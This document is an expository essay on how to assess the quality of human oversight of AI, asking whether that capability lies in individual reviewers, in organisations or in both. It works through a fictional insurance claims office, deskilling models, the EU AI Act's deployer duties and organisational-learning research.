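# Assessing organisations and assessing individual professionals for the quality of human oversight of AI

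## Who checks AI at work, and what an assessment of them could measure

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system's output and intervening when it is wrong or harmful. This is now an ordinary part of many professional jobs. A radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked up, a lawyer checks a contract summary that a language model wrote, and an insurance claims handler approves or corrects a payout that a program proposed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI systems in 26 domains, which found that 74% of the systems relied primarily on human evaluation.

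Employers, auditors and regulators want to know how well people check AI at work, but they differ on what to examine. Some test the people who do the checking, while others examine the rules, staffing and records of the organisation that employs them. The choice depends on whether the ability to oversee AI belongs to a person, an organisation, or the two together.

### A claims office with 40 reviewers

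At a fictional insurer, an AI system reads each household claim and recommends paying, reducing or refusing it. Forty reviewers see the recommendations one at a time, can open the claim file with one click, and approve or correct each recommendation. A regulator writes to ask how good the office's oversight is.

The regulator could be asking about a single decision. Suppose an AI system overlooks a customer's add-on cover for burst pipes and recommends refusing their claim for one, and a reviewer approves the refusal. Oversight failed in that case, but one failure is weak evidence about the reviewer, who may have corrected a dozen similar mistakes that month.

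To learn about the reviewer, the insurer needs many decisions for which it already knows the right answer. It can get them by using seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real or realistic AI outputs. The catch rate is the share of presented AI errors that a person or workflow catches under stated working conditions. A reviewer who corrects 35 of 50 seeded errors has a catch rate of 70%. The conditions are part of the result because the same reviewer might do better with twice as long per claim.

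A workflow is the route a claim takes through the office. Suppose a senior reviewer rechecks every refusal that the 40 reviewers approve. Out of 100 wrong refusals, the 40 reviewers stop 70 and the senior reviewer stops half of the remaining 30. The workflow's catch rate is then 0.70 + (0.30 × 0.50) = 0.85, although none of the 40 has improved. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development and clinical trials, works at this level. It treats human review as a control that needs direct evidence of effectiveness, since workload, incomplete information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it. The choice of AI system also affects how much human review a workflow needs. In one comparison that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone, yet one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6% to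 reach the same reliability target.

Finally, the regulator might mean the firm, in this case the insurer. It decides how many claims a reviewer must close in a day, and whether anyone collects the corrections and tells the software's supplier about the missed add-ons. The insurer may also run other offices with other AI tools.

The unit of analysis is the thing a measurement describes, such as a decision, a reviewer, a workflow or a firm. Converting a score for one unit into a score for another requires further statistical assumptions.

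### Who counts as an overseer

An overseer is a person whose job includes checking AI output and who has the authority to correct, reject or escalate it. Most definitions include this power to act. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes oversight as supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects.

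Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight consists of roles, and that one person may fill several. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In the claims office, a reviewer who corrects a refusal is doing real-time oversight. An analyst who notices that refusals of pipe claims have doubled since spring is doing systemic oversight, and a compliance officer who reads the complaints and orders a fix is doing compliance oversight. A test of the 40 reviewers would leave out the analyst and the compliance officer, even though either might prevent more wrong refusals than any one reviewer. Gaube and colleagues judge how effective oversight is as a whole by whether harm becomes less likely and less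 severe.

### Skill, propensity and outcome

Assessments of overseers easily confuse what a person can do (skill), what they tend to do (propensity) and what happened (outcome). A reviewer may know household insurance policies well enough to spot when the AI system has missed an add-on, yet still approve most of its claim refusals without opening the file. If the system makes no mistakes that week, every customer still gets the right answer.

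Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can separate part of skill from part of propensity. It distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell a faulty case from a sound one, from response bias, the readiness to call a case faulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that judge other models' answers, draws on decades of such research on human operators, which found that decision aids can shift response bias without changing sensitivity.

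The calculation uses the catch rate H, which is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects, and F, the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and response bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. For example, if Marta rejects 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of correct ones, while Joost rejects 50% and 5%, her d′ is 1.68 and his is 1.64, so they tell good recommendations from bad about equally well. Her c is 0 and his is 0.82, which means he needs stronger evidence of an error before he rejects a recommendation.

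Their results still differ a good deal. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, Marta stops 40 of the errors and overturns 190 sound recommendations, while Joost stops 25 and overturns about 48. Which of them does the better job depends on how much harm a wrong refusal does compared with a needless correction. Marta has the higher catch rate, but a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would have a perfect one, so an assessment also needs to include the rate of false alarms.

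A person's standing in these respects can change. Capability state is a name for that standing at a given time: the skills, judgement and reliance habits that a person needs to oversee AI in a given kind of task. The term has no agreed definition. Its nearest published relative comes from Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, who represent a person before work episode t as a list of components:

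X_t = (C_t, J_t, R_t, M_t, B_t, A_t)

The letters stand for competence, judgement, reliance propensity, motivation or self-monitoring, internalised biases and agency. They offer the list as an illustration, to be adapted to each field, and make no claim that it is a complete psychology. The outcome of the episode is a separate quantity:

Y_t = H(X_t, Z_t, P_t, K_t)

In this equation, H is a function, unrelated to the catch rate above. Z_t is the AI system, P_t is how it delivers its help, and K_t is the task and its context. The person is one of four inputs, so a good or bad outcome alone does not reveal that person's state. Each episode may also change the state the person brings to the next one.

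Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment that shows why a single score can mislead. Vicente and colleagues had 86 medical students practise a diagnostic task, some with a simulated AI adviser and some without. The adviser was right on most cases but consistently wrong on one class of difficult cases. When the students later worked alone, those who had practised with the adviser repeated its error, but were also slightly more accurate on cases where it had been right. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single shift in decision threshold could produce both effects. They treat the result only as an illustration, because the original significance tests counted each student's many answers as independent.

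How an assessor collects evidence also matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants wearing eye-tracking glasses completed six programming tasks with an AI agent, whose work contained a silent defect, a blatant defect or none. The study measured perceived oversight by asking participants how confident and thorough they had been, and behavioural oversight by recording what they did to look for evidence beyond the agent's first output. It counted oversight as effective if they found and dealt with the seeded defect. The insurer could take similar measurements with a staff survey, a software log of who opened which file, and seeded errors in the queue. The survey and the log are cheap, but a reviewer can feel careful, open every file and still miss the add-on.

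### What the employer sets, and how outsiders rate it

Organisational policy covers anything the employer sets that affects checking: rules, quotas, staffing, incentives, training, software defaults and authority to override. Much of it never appears in a policy document. For example, if claims software opens with "approve" already selected, that default is a policy, whoever chose it. The training framework *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) combines written and built-in measures, including guidance on when staff should question or verify AI output, interfaces that discourage approval by default, and periodic reassessment of how far staff rely on the system.

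A maturity model is a scale, often of five levels, that rates how developed an organisation's practices are. The one in *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) has a row for monitoring and control that ranges from no specific process to systems that proactively and continuously identify new risks. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) places organisations on a five-level scale for "workforce capability sustainability", though it treats the levels as analytical categories and not as stages of maturity. Its lower levels include firms that do not systematically address how AI affects their employees' skills, and a higher one describes firms that track those effects. The scale rates what a firm does about skill, so an insurer on a low level could still employ excellent reviewers, at least for a while.

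In an audit, someone who is not responsible for the work examines evidence against stated criteria. A claims manager's review of her own team's figures is useful, but it is not an audit because she is responsible for the team's work. A visit from an outside consultant who has no criteria to check against is not an audit either.

### How EU law divides the matter

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, distinguishes providers, which supply AI systems, from deployers, which use them. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* quotes the Act's definition of a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The insurer is therefore a deployer. The three articles that matter most for oversight, 4, 14 and 26, place duties on providers and deployers but none on the individual reviewer.

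Article 14 concerns the design of high-risk systems, meaning those in products or uses that the Act singles out for stricter rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The deployer must receive it in a form that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Because these requirements concern only what overseers are able to do, a claims system could meet them all in an office where nobody ever overrides it. The article prescribes a workflow only for certain biometric identification systems, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and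 border control.

Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This clause mixes individual and organisational units of analysis, because competence belongs to the reviewer, while authority and support come from the employer. The article also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation and keep its logs for at least six months, but it sets no test of competence and no minimum catch rate. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as their proof of oversight. A chart can show that the insurer assigned the task, but not that the people on it are competent.

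Article 4, on AI literacy, originally required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (wording reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". It adds that organisations need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The lawmakers said that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The insurer can now comply by running suitable training, regardless of how much its reviewers learn from it.

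The same regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Article 4 already applies. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real", which is fair for Articles 14 and 26 but understates the change to Article 4.

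Article 26 will apply to the claims office only if its AI system counts as high-risk, which IAPP says depends on the system's intended purpose, function and actual use. IAPP gives routing insurance claims as an example of a use that needs a written and approved classification from the firm. The date the system reached the market also matters. For most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply, those rules bind users only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

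### Three views of where the capability lies

The law thus requires both competent people and an organisation that supports them, but it does not specify which an assessor should measure. There are currently three proposed answers.

On the first view, the ability to oversee AI belongs to individuals, who take their skill, judgement and habits with them when they change employers.

Organisations have their own ability to oversee AI, which lies in their routines, staffing, second checks and records and can outlast any particular reviewer.

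On the third view, the capability belongs to the person and their working conditions together, so a reviewer's score is valid only for the pace of work, software and authority they had when assessed.

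## The case that oversight capability belongs to individual people

Suppose Marta, who rejects 80% of the AI system's wrong recommendations, leaves the insurer for a competitor. She takes her knowledge of household policies with her, along with her habit of opening the file before she approves a refusal. The insurer keeps her login and the manual she worked from, but it loses her ability to notice a missed add-on. On the individual view of oversight, only people notice that something looks odd, doubt it and decide to act, and they gain or lose this ability through practice. On this view, an organisation has no capability state of its own. The insurer's "capability" is shorthand for how many of its 40 reviewers are in each state.

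The premise comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who wrote in *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning* (1989) that "all learning takes place inside individual human heads". An organisation can therefore learn only when its members learn something or when it takes on new members who know something the existing ones don't. Simon warned against saying that an organisation "knows" things, because it usually matters who knows them and whether that person is there when the decision comes up. For example, if only the analyst has worked out that the AI system misses add-ons, the reviewers will keep approving the refusals.

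Simon also wrote that a world-class expert remembers roughly 50,000 familiar patterns, each tied to cues that bring it to mind, and needs at least ten years of full-time work to acquire them. A physician who sees a symptom remembers the disease that often goes with it and the tests that would confirm it. A claims reviewer needs far fewer patterns, but the words "burst pipe" can remind the reviewer of the add-on in the same way. Simon acknowledged that files and data banks hold some of what an organisation has learned. He also expected that a group could keep its pattern of communication after every member had been replaced, which supports the rival view.

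### What each use of AI leaves behind

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues give the individual view a formal shape. They add an equation that updates X_t, their list of the components of a person's state, after each use of AI:

X_{t+1} = T(X_t)

The form of T depends on the AI system, how its help reaches the person, the task and its context, and the time that passes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues do not assume that the change is linear, predictable or directly observable. They call what a person carries forward from past AI use the residual human state. If Joost approves a refusal without reading it and it turns out to be correct, he may rely on the system slightly more next time, and he gets no practice reading the policy.

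None of this will show in the quality of the decisions he makes with the AI. In the earlier example, with 50 errors among 1,000 recommendations, Marta made 800 correct decisions and Joost about 928, counting every sound recommendation they overturned as a mistake. A colleague who approved all 1,000 without reading them would catch none of the errors but still make 950 correct decisions, more than either Marta or Joost.

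An unaided test, which measures a professional's own performance with the AI switched off, gets closer to the person's state. It still needs careful reading. If Joost does worse without the system, he may just be missing a useful tool, as an accountant would without a spreadsheet. To show that AI use changed him, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues require a comparison with a different history:

ΔX = Φ(X_0, Γ) − Φ(X_0, Γ_c)

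Here Γ is the series of episodes a person went through, Γ_c is an alternative series, and Φ gives the final state of someone who started at X_0. The alternative series can include AI. For instance, the insurer could compare two years of ordinary approvals with two years in which reviewers wrote down their own decision before they saw the system's. Nobody goes through both series, so researchers have to compare the averages of similar groups.

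Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which some classes practised mathematics with an AI tutor and others without AI. The tutor raised practice scores by 0.361 on a scale from 0 to 1. On an exam without AI a few minutes later, the difference between the groups was −0.004, and the confidence interval ruled out a benefit above 0.033. The exam came too soon to measure lasting skill, but it shows that people's results with AI can be a poor guide to their results without it.

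The comparison group can also change after people stop using the AI. Corbett and Tangen recruited 375 people who held a strong misconception about psychology. Some discussed it with an AI that argued against it, while others had a neutral conversation with an AI. Immediately afterwards, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower in the first group on a 100-point scale, and two months later the gap was 20.8 points. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues estimate that about 62% of this narrowing came from weakening belief in the neutral group, rather than from forgetting in the first group. The estimate assumes no unmeasured differences between people who dropped out and those who stayed.

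### From the delivery of help to an employer's rules

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues use the term "interaction policy" for the way an AI's help reaches a person. A system can give its answer first, offer hints, or tell users afterwards whether they were right. Cabitza and Vicente tried several such policies on medical students, who later diagnosed cases alone. On 30 cases that depended on a hidden rule, students who had received feedback after each practice case got 56% right, compared with 48% for those who had received only advice and 46% for those who had received advice and seen how confident the AI was.

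This may not show better learning, because the correct answer to all 30 cases was "positive" and the feedback group did worse on the other 40. The students may only have become more willing to say "positive", a shift in response bias with no gain in sensitivity. Birth month determined each student's group, so the comparison also assumes that birth month is unrelated to diagnostic ability. Still, the result suggests that the form of the help can affect what people do once it is gone.

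When an insurer buys software that displays a recommendation before the reviewer has read the claim, it directly sets the interaction policy. None of the four studies that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues analysed varied an employer's rules on matters such as quotas, staffing or bonuses, so extending their findings to those rules is an inference. The inference is plausible because T depends partly on context, and a quota that leaves 90 seconds per claim is part of the context of each episode. Direct evidence has to come from experiments on working conditions and deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task.

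If the inference holds, a reviewer could keep the same job title and override button for years while becoming less able to do the job or use the button. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues make a similar point about people who remain formally "in the loop". They do not object to dependence on AI as such, and they leave each field to decide which abilities its people must keep.

### When skill and delegation affect each other

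The update equation does not specify where years of AI use will lead. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) work this out in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, using a simplified model of a person in which two quantities change. Skill, θ, is how well the person can be expected to do the task alone, from 0 to 1. Delegation, p, is the share of tasks they hand to the AI. In the claims office, handing over a task would mean approving the recommendation without working through the claim.

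dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they do themselves, and learn more when their skill is lower. They lose skill through the tasks they hand over, at a rate set by Δ. The second equation compares the person's expected loss, (1 − θ)², with that of an AI whose skill is θ_a. The person delegates more when the AI's expected loss is lower than their own, and less when it is higher. The constant κ sets how quickly they adjust, and the factors in front of the brackets keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

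If the share of tasks a person delegates, p, is fixed, their skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) regardless of where it started. With Δ = 2 and 30% of tasks delegated, that is 0.54. If people instead adjust how much they delegate based on results, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. Which one a person reaches depends on which side of a boundary they start on.

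Huang and Vishnoi's default values are Δ = 2 and an AI skill of 0.5. With these values, the boundary for a person whose skill is also 0.5 is one third. Someone who begins by delegating 30% of tasks gets enough practice to overtake the AI, and then delegates progressively less. An equally skilled colleague who begins at 37% falls behind the AI, sees that it does better and delegates more. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the boundary for these two people drops to one ninth or lower, so both eventually lose their skill. A more capable AI therefore leads more people towards full delegation, and makes their results look better for a while.

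This supports the individual view, because two people with the same software, rules and initial skill can end up at opposite extremes of skill, and an office average would describe neither of them. But the result is theoretical, and Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted it to real workers. Their θ also measures skill at doing a task, which may differ from skill at finding someone else's mistakes. In the main version, people learn nothing from tasks they delegate, whereas reviewers at least see the AI's work. Huang and Vishnoi therefore try a variant in which people learn from AI output at rate β. The lower outcome then rises from zero to βθ_a/(β + Δ), which is half the AI's skill if β equals Δ. A reviewer at that level would still be poorly equipped to correct the AI.

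*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses a similar pair of equations and reaches more specific conclusions. In its simulations, average human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80, then falls to 0.59 when AI capability reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. Recovery from near zero is extremely slow because people need some remaining skill to learn from practice. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability than in the baseline simulation.

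These figures rest on weak data. Park and colleagues set the rate of forgetting in each of four fields from a single observation, which they acknowledge cannot test the model. For education, they used an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which exam scores fell 17% among pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues corrected for the small number of classrooms, this fall was no longer statistically detectable. Park and colleagues also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, but many other things changed in those schools between 2003 and 2022. The general idea that practice protects skill is more believable than a threshold at 0.85.

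### A worked example with two states

A coarser model is easier to apply to a whole workforce. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) divides workers into high-skilled and low-skilled. The chance of moving between the two groups depends on the task and on whether the worker does it or delegates it. In the paper's illustrative numbers, a low-skilled worker has a 30% chance of moving up after doing a training task and no chance after delegating it. A high-skilled worker has a 10% chance of dropping down after delegating a routine task, compared with 3% after doing it. Under the best long-run strategy that Yang and colleagues calculated, low-skilled workers do the training tasks themselves, even though delegating them would bring a higher immediate reward.

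The claims office can be modelled in the same way. Say that a reviewer is either practised or lapsed. Each quarter a practised reviewer lapses with probability a, and a lapsed one recovers with probability b. If s_t is the lapsed share in quarter t, the expected share in the next quarter is

s_{t+1} = s_t(1 − b) + (1 − s_t)a

The share stops changing when as many people lapse as recover, at s = a/(a + b). The probabilities below are invented and cover two hypothetical cases. In the first, reviewers always work with the AI. In the second, the insurer has them decide some claims every week with the AI switched off.

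| | AI always on | Regular unaided practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lapsing per quarter (a) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Chance of recovering per quarter (b) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Long-run lapsed share | 67% | 25% |
| Lapsed reviewers out of 40 | about 27 | 10 |
| Average time before a practised reviewer lapses | 10 quarters | 25 quarters |
| Average time before a lapsed reviewer recovers | 20 quarters | about 8 quarters |

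The decline is gradual. If all 40 reviewers are practised when the AI arrives, about 13 will have lapsed after one year and 19 after two, so an assessment in the first year would understate the eventual decline. The long-run share depends on both probabilities. Lowering a to 0.04 without changing b would reduce it only to 44%, and raising b to 0.12 without changing a would reduce it only to 45%.

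In this example, the insurer's policy changed the probabilities, but the states were those of individual reviewers. If the office closed, the practised reviewers would still be practised when they started their next jobs. How long they stayed practised would depend on the probabilities at their new employers.

The formula applies only if all reviewers are equally likely to lapse and equally likely to recover. Suppose b is 0.05 for everyone, but half the reviewers have a 2% chance of lapsing each quarter and the other half 18%. The average is still 10%, but the long-run lapsed share is 53% instead of 67%. In the example, reviewers also lapse and recover independently of one another, so the number lapsed would usually be within about three of the expected 27. A software update that encouraged everyone to click "approve" could make many reviewers lapse in the same quarter, and the number would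 then vary much more.

Two further assumptions are that a reviewer who lapsed long ago recovers as easily as one who lapsed recently, which Park and colleagues' model contradicts, and that nobody leaves. If the insurer replaced two randomly chosen reviewers each quarter with practised recruits, the long-run share of lapsed reviewers would fall from 67% to about 49%, even with the AI always on. Hiring practised recruits is the second of Simon's two ways for an organisation to learn, and it doesn't require any existing staff to improve.

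### Methodological individualism

Describing an office through its members has a long history in the philosophy of social science. Methodological individualism is the doctrine that explanations of social phenomena must show how they result from what individuals do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, the sociologist Max Weber accepted everyday talk of companies making plans or suffering losses, but he wanted sociologists to treat such bodies as the outcome of "the particular acts of individual persons". Weber thought that we understand an action by grasping the motive behind it, and that only individuals have motives.

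The economist Friedrich Hayek added that people often produce a pattern none of them intended. In his example, people walking through a wood each take the easiest route, which makes that route slightly easier for the next person, until a path forms. An office could similarly develop a habit of approving pipe refusals with little scrutiny, as each reviewer notices how rarely colleagues query them.

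J.W.N. Watkins, a student of the philosopher Karl Popper, distinguished "half-way" explanations, which link one large-scale fact to another, from "rock-bottom" explanations, which refer to individuals' beliefs, dispositions and circumstances. Saying that oversight worsened after the insurer raised its quota would be a half-way explanation. A rock-bottom explanation would describe how reviewers responded, perhaps by no longer opening the file when a refusal looked routine.

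The political theorist Jon Elster gave a practical reason to examine individuals: a group can have an interest that its members have little incentive to serve. The insurer benefits when reviewers catch errors, but a reviewer whose bonus depends on closed claims may prefer to leave the checking to the senior reviewer. An assessor who looked only at the insurer's interests would miss this. In strategic management, *Building micro-foundations for the routines, capabilities, and performance links* applies the doctrine to firms. It argues that no mechanism links a firm's capabilities to its results solely at the firm level, and that these capabilities are useful shorthand for complicated patterns of individual action.

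In *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, Lukes (1968) pointed out that methodological individualism draws some of its appeal from a truism. Organisations consist of people, together with rules and roles, but it does not follow that only facts about individuals can explain what happens in them. He also distinguished descriptions of individuals that presuppose nothing about society, such as a brain state, from those that make sense only where certain institutions exist, such as cashing a cheque or voting. Individualists who exclude the second kind lose most ordinary explanations, but those who include it are already referring to institutions. Lukes saw little point in letting explanations mention the bank teller but not the bank.

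This objection applies to oversight. "Marta overrode the refusal" presupposes an insurer, a claims procedure and a rule that gives her the authority to override. An individualist can accept this and reply that Marta and Joost work under the same rules but catch different numbers of errors. For assessment, this seems a good reply, since testing individuals makes sense wherever they differ, whether or not every explanation has to end with them. It does not support the stronger claim that an organisation has no capability at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* describes the opposing position, that some explanations in purely social terms are complete. The worked example gives this position some support, because the 67% follows from a and b regardless of which reviewers lapsed.

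### Whether "practised" and "lapsed" are real states

Another objection is that these two states are only labels. Skill varies by degrees, with no obvious moment at which a reviewer "lapses". The insurer will get different values for a and b if it counts reviewers as lapsed below a 60% catch rate than if it sets the cut-off at 70%. Skill also depends on the task. Joost may be excellent on burst pipes and poor on subsidence, in which case there is no single answer to whether he is practised.

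Huang and Vishnoi's model offers a partial reply. In the model, skill is continuous, but people who adjust how much they delegate based on results drift towards one extreme or the other. Over time few would remain in the middle, so the exact cut-off would matter little. People also ended up in one of two regimes in a version of the model with two separate skills. But this reply holds only if reviewers can choose how much they delegate. If the insurer fixed the amount of unaided work, the model would have a single stable level of skill, and the line between practised and lapsed reviewers would be a matter of convention.

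The individual view does not depend on the two labels. An assessor could report the full spread of the 40 reviewers' scores for each type of claim, and the scores would still belong to individual people. Labels become useful when the insurer must make a yes-or-no decision, such as who may approve refusals without a second check. For comparisons between groups, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest difference that would matter in practice for each component of a person's state, and calling a component better or worse only when the evidence shows a larger difference. Calling it unchanged would require evidence that any difference is smaller than that, not just a failure to find one.

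To find out whether real reviewers fall into two groups, the insurer could test them unaided every few months and record how often they approve without opening the file. If Huang and Vishnoi are right, scores that start close together should move apart as reviewers who delegate more fall behind. If the scores stay spread around one middle value, the insurer would do better to report averages and ranges for each type of claim than to count lapsed reviewers.

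## The case that organisations have oversight capability of their own

If the insurer replaces one of the claims office's 40 reviewers each month, starting with the longest-serving, nobody from the original group remains after 40 months. The office may still stop 85 of every 100 wrong refusals, because it has kept its senior reviewer's recheck, its log of corrections and its habit of showing newcomers past mistakes. On the organisational view, this capability belongs to the insurer.

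The view combines two separate claims, that a capability can outlast everyone who contributes to it and that there are some capabilities no single member has, even when nobody has left. An assessor who tests reviewers one at a time would miss both kinds of capability.

### Routines as an organisation's memory

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the economists Nelson and Winter (1982) called a repeated pattern of activity a "routine". They compared an organisation's routines to a person's skills, such as typing or serving a tennis ball, which people can perform without being able to fully explain them. They argued that organisations "remember by doing", retaining their working knowledge by using it, much as people keep up a skill.

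In Nelson and Winter's account, each member of an organisation has a repertoire of tasks and learns from incoming messages which one to do and when. A message can be an instruction, a date on the calendar or a half-finished product arriving on an assembly line. Members have to interpret these messages, which are often in a local dialect. An experienced claims reviewer might understand from the note "check cover" that they should look for add-ons, while a newcomer might learn almost nothing from it. Nelson and Winter therefore thought that an organisation could have all the ingredients and the recipe and still be unable to perform. A competitor that hired 40 excellent reviewers and copied the insurer's manual would lack the shared understanding that coordinates their work.

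If practice preserves routines, an organisation may lose the ability to carry out procedures that nobody uses. The insurer's manual may explain how to suspend the AI system, but after three years without a suspension, staff may not know whom to call. Nelson and Winter also suggested that a firm with widely separated sites may hold its organisational memory mainly at the individual sites. Good oversight at one of the insurer's offices would then be weak evidence of good oversight at another.

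They conceded that members' own memories hold most of the information, and that there is "substantial truth" in reducing an organisation's knowledge to that of its members. But they added that this knowledge is useful only in a context, which includes files, manuals and message boards. The argument shows that oversight depends on how people and records work together, but not that an organisation knows anything apart from its people.

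### A ship that replaces its whole crew

The best-known evidence that a capability can survive turnover comes from US Navy aircraft carriers. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported that almost the entire crew of a carrier changes about every 40 months, yet it continues to perform at a high level. They thought that probably nobody in the Navy was familiar with all the tasks and connections involved in flight operations. Written procedures helped less than one might expect, because they recorded past errors to avoid but gave little guidance on how to make the whole system run well.

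Rochlin and colleagues identified three mechanisms that pass the knowledge on. Chief petty officers, many with long service in one specialty, move among similar ships. Many officers and some of the crew have served on other carriers. The Navy also replaces people continually, even during deployment, so newcomers always join colleagues who already know the ship, and almost everyone aboard is both teaching and learning.

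The claims office could work the same way. With one replacement a month, each recruit would join 39 colleagues with an average of about 20 months' experience. If the insurer replaced all 40 reviewers at once, the turnover would be just as complete, but nobody would be there to teach the newcomers.

Two of the Navy's mechanisms consist of experienced people arriving from elsewhere, as Simon's account of organisational learning would predict. The ship adds an arrangement that turns a changing group of people into a working crew. The original research was also limited to subunits such as flight operations, which, as *Organizing for Reliability* points out, do not necessarily represent the whole organisation.

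A routine can also survive without being a good one. Levitt and March (1988) observed that routines pass on the lessons of past experience but not the experience itself, so members may follow a rule without knowing what it was for. *Organizing for Reliability* describes a gun drill that puzzled observers until a First World War veteran explained that one soldier was holding the horses, which were no longer there. A claims office could keep checking for an error that a software update removed two years ago, or teach each recruit to approve refusals of pipe claims without reading them.

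Using AI may weaken the transmission itself. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that organisational capability depends on people's sustained participation, including mentoring and training juniors. When AI output looks good, managers may conclude that they can stop hiring, and the loss of capability becomes visible only when something unfamiliar goes wrong. The paper is a conceptual synthesis that draws mainly on software engineering, so it describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The insurer's office can survive the departure of any one reviewer and still fail once too few experienced reviewers remain to teach new ones.

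### Memory outside the pilots' heads

The claim that a group can have a capability that no single member has needs a different kind of evidence. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, the cognitive scientist Hutchins (1995) looked for such a capability in an airliner's two-pilot cockpit. As the aircraft slows for landing, the crew must extend flaps and slats, movable surfaces that change the wing's shape, so that the wing still produces enough lift. The right speed for each extension depends on the aircraft's weight, and mistakes can be fatal.

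Hutchins described the procedure for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 jet. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display and finds the matching card in a booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds lists a minimum speed of 227 knots with the flaps and slats retracted, 177 with only the slats extended, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. That pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of their own airspeed dial. When the needle nears a marker, the pilot who is flying calls for the next wing setting.

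By then neither pilot has to recall a number, because they can compare a needle with a marker. Hutchins concluded that the speed bugs are part of how "the cockpit system remembers speeds" and do not change the pilots' own memory. The arrangement also gives the crew several chances to catch a mistake. Each card shows the weight beside the speeds and usually sits a few inches below the weight display, so either pilot can notice if it is the wrong card. Before landing, the pilots compare the markers on both dials.

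This is an example of distributed cognition, in which people and objects together do work, such as remembering, that psychologists usually study in individuals. Testing both pilots' memories would be a poor way to judge how reliably the crew keeps to its speeds. Hutchins based his account on operating manuals and observations of more than 100 flights, but he did not measure error rates with and without the markers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

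The insurer could make a similar change by showing each customer's add-ons next to the AI's recommendation, so that reviewers would not have to remember to open the file. The office would probably catch more of these errors, even though no reviewer would have learned anything new about insurance.

### How members combine their work

The way people work together, as well as good equipment, can help a group do better than its members' separate abilities suggest. Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts also studied carrier flight decks, and in 1993 they proposed the idea of a collective mind. Psych Safety's *Collective Mind in Organizations* quotes their definition, "a pattern of heedful interrelations of actions in a social system". People act heedfully when they understand how their work connects with everyone else's and shape it accordingly.

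Say Marta writes "add-on missed" whenever she corrects a refusal, because she knows that the analyst searches for such notes. Joost corrects the same refusals but leaves the notes field blank. Their catch rates on these claims are identical, but only Marta's corrections help the office find the fault in the software. This kind of coordination explains how equally skilled groups can perform differently. A capability that depends on it is fragile, because it lasts only as long as people keep acting that way.

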